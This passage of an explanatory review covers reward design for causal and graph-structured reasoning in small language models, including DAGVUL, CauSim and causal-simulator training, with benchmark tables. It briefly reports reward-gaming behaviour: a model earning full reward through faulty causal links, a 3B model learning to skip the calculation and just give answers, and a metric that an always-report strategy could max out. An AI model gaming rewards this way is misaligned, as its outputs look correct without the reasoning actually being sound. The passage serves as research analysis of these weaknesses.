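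$$R = \omega_1\,\delta_{\text{close}} + \omega_2\,\delta_{\text{final}}$$

The first term, $\delta_{\text{close}}$, comes from a fixed rule that checks whether every path from a fact reaches a conclusion. The second, $\delta_{\text{final}}$, comes from DeepSeek-R1, which judges whether the conclusion matches the known cause. The weights $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ set how much each term counts.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) independently supports rewarding more than the answer and starting with good examples. It found that rewarding outcomes alone is not enough to make answers depend on the reasoning or to make the reasoning verifiable. Fine-tuning first on a small set of high-quality reasoning examples substantially improved both.

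Lu and colleagues tested DAGVUL on 114 pieces of real code, both with and without telling the model which type of fault to look for. They scored it by reasoning F1, which counts a fault as found only if the model explains it correctly.

| Model | Method | Fault type not named | Fault type named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Reinforcement learning with an ordinary chain of thought | 58.06% | 67.29% |
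| Qwen3 8B | DAGVUL | 70.97% | 77.50% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 8B | Reinforcement learning with an ordinary chain of thought | 56.57% | 64.22% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 8B | DAGVUL | 61.05% | 78.90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Best of four prompting methods | 74.58% | 76.11% |

The paper's main comparison is 78.90 against 76.11 per cent. In accuracy, the difference is four pieces of code out of 114 (91 against 87), which could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model with no special training for the task, did better than both small models when nobody named the type of fault. Coming close to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one narrow task is still a considerable result for an 8B model.

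The comparison with models that use an ordinary chain of thought is more informative, because they received the same reward for a correct conclusion. DAGVUL scored 4 to 15 points higher. Removing the reward for structure lowered Qwen's score from 70.97 to 64.71 per cent, and removing the reward for the conclusion lowered it to 59.70 per cent.

The training also made Qwen cautious. When the type of fault was unknown, 92 per cent of its alarms were justified, but it found and correctly explained only 58 per cent of the faults.

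### Why a complete graph can contain a false link

After training, 73 per cent of Qwen's graphs passed the structural check, up from 33 per cent. Passing means that no fact leads to a dead end, which is a property of the graph's shape. An explanation of the shop's sales could pass as well:

- Step 1: The new lights went in at the end of November.
- Step 2: Sales were 20 per cent higher in December.
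- Step 3 (from Steps 1 and 2): The lights led customers to buy more.
- Conclusion (from Step 3): The lights raised sales.

Both facts are true, every inference cites its sources, and everything leads to the conclusion. But Steps 1 and 2 don't support Step 3, and the graph leaves out a cause, Christmas. A rule that looks only at citations can't detect either problem.

The second part of DAGVUL's reward would penalise this conclusion during training, when the judge can compare it with the known cause, but the owner doesn't have that answer. The judge also checks only the conclusion, so a model could still earn the full reward for a correct conclusion reached through a faulty causal link.

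Causal graphs have the same weakness. If a model leaves age out of the drug example, its graph implies that comparing the raw recovery rates is fair. Even if the model does every later calculation correctly, it will still conclude that a harmful drug works.

How well a model arranges its steps is also a poor guide to whether the steps are right. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) gave nine models the correct sub-questions for problems that combine several facts. The models had to answer each sub-question and draw arrows between those that depend on one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Qwen3 32B scored 0.970 for its arrows but 0.419 for its answers, and GPT-5 scored 0.981 and 0.468. The scoring counts shared words, so a right answer in different words loses points, but the gap is large. Qwen3 8B drew its arrows as well as Qwen3 32B and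 answered better (0.504).

Size mattered more when the models had to break down the problem themselves. In that setting, Llama 3.1 8B recovered 34 per cent of the correct links, compared with 61 per cent for the 70B version and 89 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the 70B model only had to connect given steps, a common mistake was to skip an intermediate step and draw an arrow straight to the final answer, which can leave a graph that still looks complete.

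One way to ensure the answer depends on the graph is to have a program calculate the answer from it. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026), models with 2B to 4B parameters write a graph of arithmetic operations, and a program runs it to get the answer. The reward also counts how many intermediate values match a reference solution. On one set of generated arithmetic problems, the four models averaged 59 per cent, compared with 32 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. On competition mathematics, they averaged only 19 per cent, compared with 61 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers found signs that the models had seen that test before, which would favour free-form answers, but the graph format may also be poorly suited to such problems.

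Running a graph guarantees that the answer follows from the graph, but if the model multiplies where it should add, the program will carry out the wrong calculation. For science questions that needed a written proof, the same training raised the share of completely correct proofs only from 9 to 13 per cent.

### Training with causal simulators

Nobody can observe what the shop would have sold that December under its old lights, so real data rarely contains the answers needed to train causal reasoning. A researcher can get them from a simulator, a small program that calculates each variable from others, by changing one variable and running the program again.

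An early version of the idea, *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), trained models on "what if" questions about short programs with if-else conditions, then tested them on other kinds of program and on mathematical word problems. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write the simulators too, adding one variable at a time. The variables have meaningless four-letter names, so a model can't answer from what it knows about the world. They had Qwen2.5 3B answer questions about these simulators and trained it on its own correct solutions, starting with two variables and working up to eight.

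The table shows how often models predicted every variable correctly after a change. The medical simulators played no part in the training.

| Model | Meaningless names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

Training brought the 3B model close to GPT-5.5 on the kind of simulator used in its training. It improved less on medical simulators, where a slightly larger and newer model did better without this training.

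A simulator's answers are correct for the simulator itself, but the simulator can misrepresent the system it models. When Qwen2.5 7B translated a clinical stroke scale into a simulator, it got the causal structure and the checks right in 52 of 100 attempts, and in only 20 when it had to write the whole program at once. Training on the faulty simulators would teach a model false causal links, even though the answers would be perfectly consistent.

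Larger models have reached much higher scores on causal calculations. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) used reinforcement learning on questions from randomly generated causal graphs to raise a 14B model's score on the CaLM benchmark from 27.2 to 93.5 per cent. OpenAI's o3 scored 55.4 per cent without training on questions built the same way. With the same training as the 14B model, a 7B model reached 58.5 per cent and a 32B model 91.6. A different model, with 8B parameters, reached 86.1 per cent, so the choice of starting model mattered as well as its size.

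Rewarding the final answer may teach very small models to skip the calculation. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025; not the DAGVUL team) trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to calculate probabilities from causal graphs. The 7B and 32B models learned to work through the graph in smaller steps and made fewer errors. Before training, the 3B model tried to calculate but seldom succeeded, and afterwards it often gave an answer with no calculation. *CauSim*'s 3B model may have avoided this because it started with simulators small enough for it to get some right. In that study, training only on the largest simulators worked less well than building up to them.

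### How far the training carries over

The next table covers tests that differ from the training task. For CDCR-SFT, "before" means the best prompting method.

| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Yan, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Events in two other text collections | 52% and 53% | 67% and 65% |
| Zhao and Yan, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Events in different sentences | 60% | 70% |
| CDCR-SFT, Llama 3.1 8B | Effects of changes to a process | 52% | 56% |
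| CDCR-SFT, Llama 3.1 8B | Recognising false text | 52% | 55% |
| *CauSim*, Qwen2.5 3B | Medical simulators | 18% | 31% |

Zhao and Yan's gains carry over well to new texts, but all the tests involve the same task, deciding whether one event in a passage caused another. When the prompt suggested the wrong answer, their model's mean accuracy fell only from 66.0 to 63.1 per cent. CDCR-SFT had the most varied tests and the smallest gains on them. DAGVUL had the narrowest tests. It was tested on 114 pieces of code from a collection of 417, from which the researchers removed everything that shared a code change with the training data. All the types of fault in the test had appeared in training.

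A more basic difference is that the simulator questions state which variables affect which, and the model has to work out the consequences, while the shop owner wants to know whether the lights affected sales at all.

One of Chen, Chen and Lu's tests comes closer to the situation in which a model may lack the evidence to answer. They removed two necessary facts from each question and told the models to report if the information was insufficient. The 14B model did so 86.5 per cent of the time, up from 51.9 per cent before reinforcement learning. However, the prompt had told the models to look for missing information, and a model that always reported it would have scored 100 per cent.
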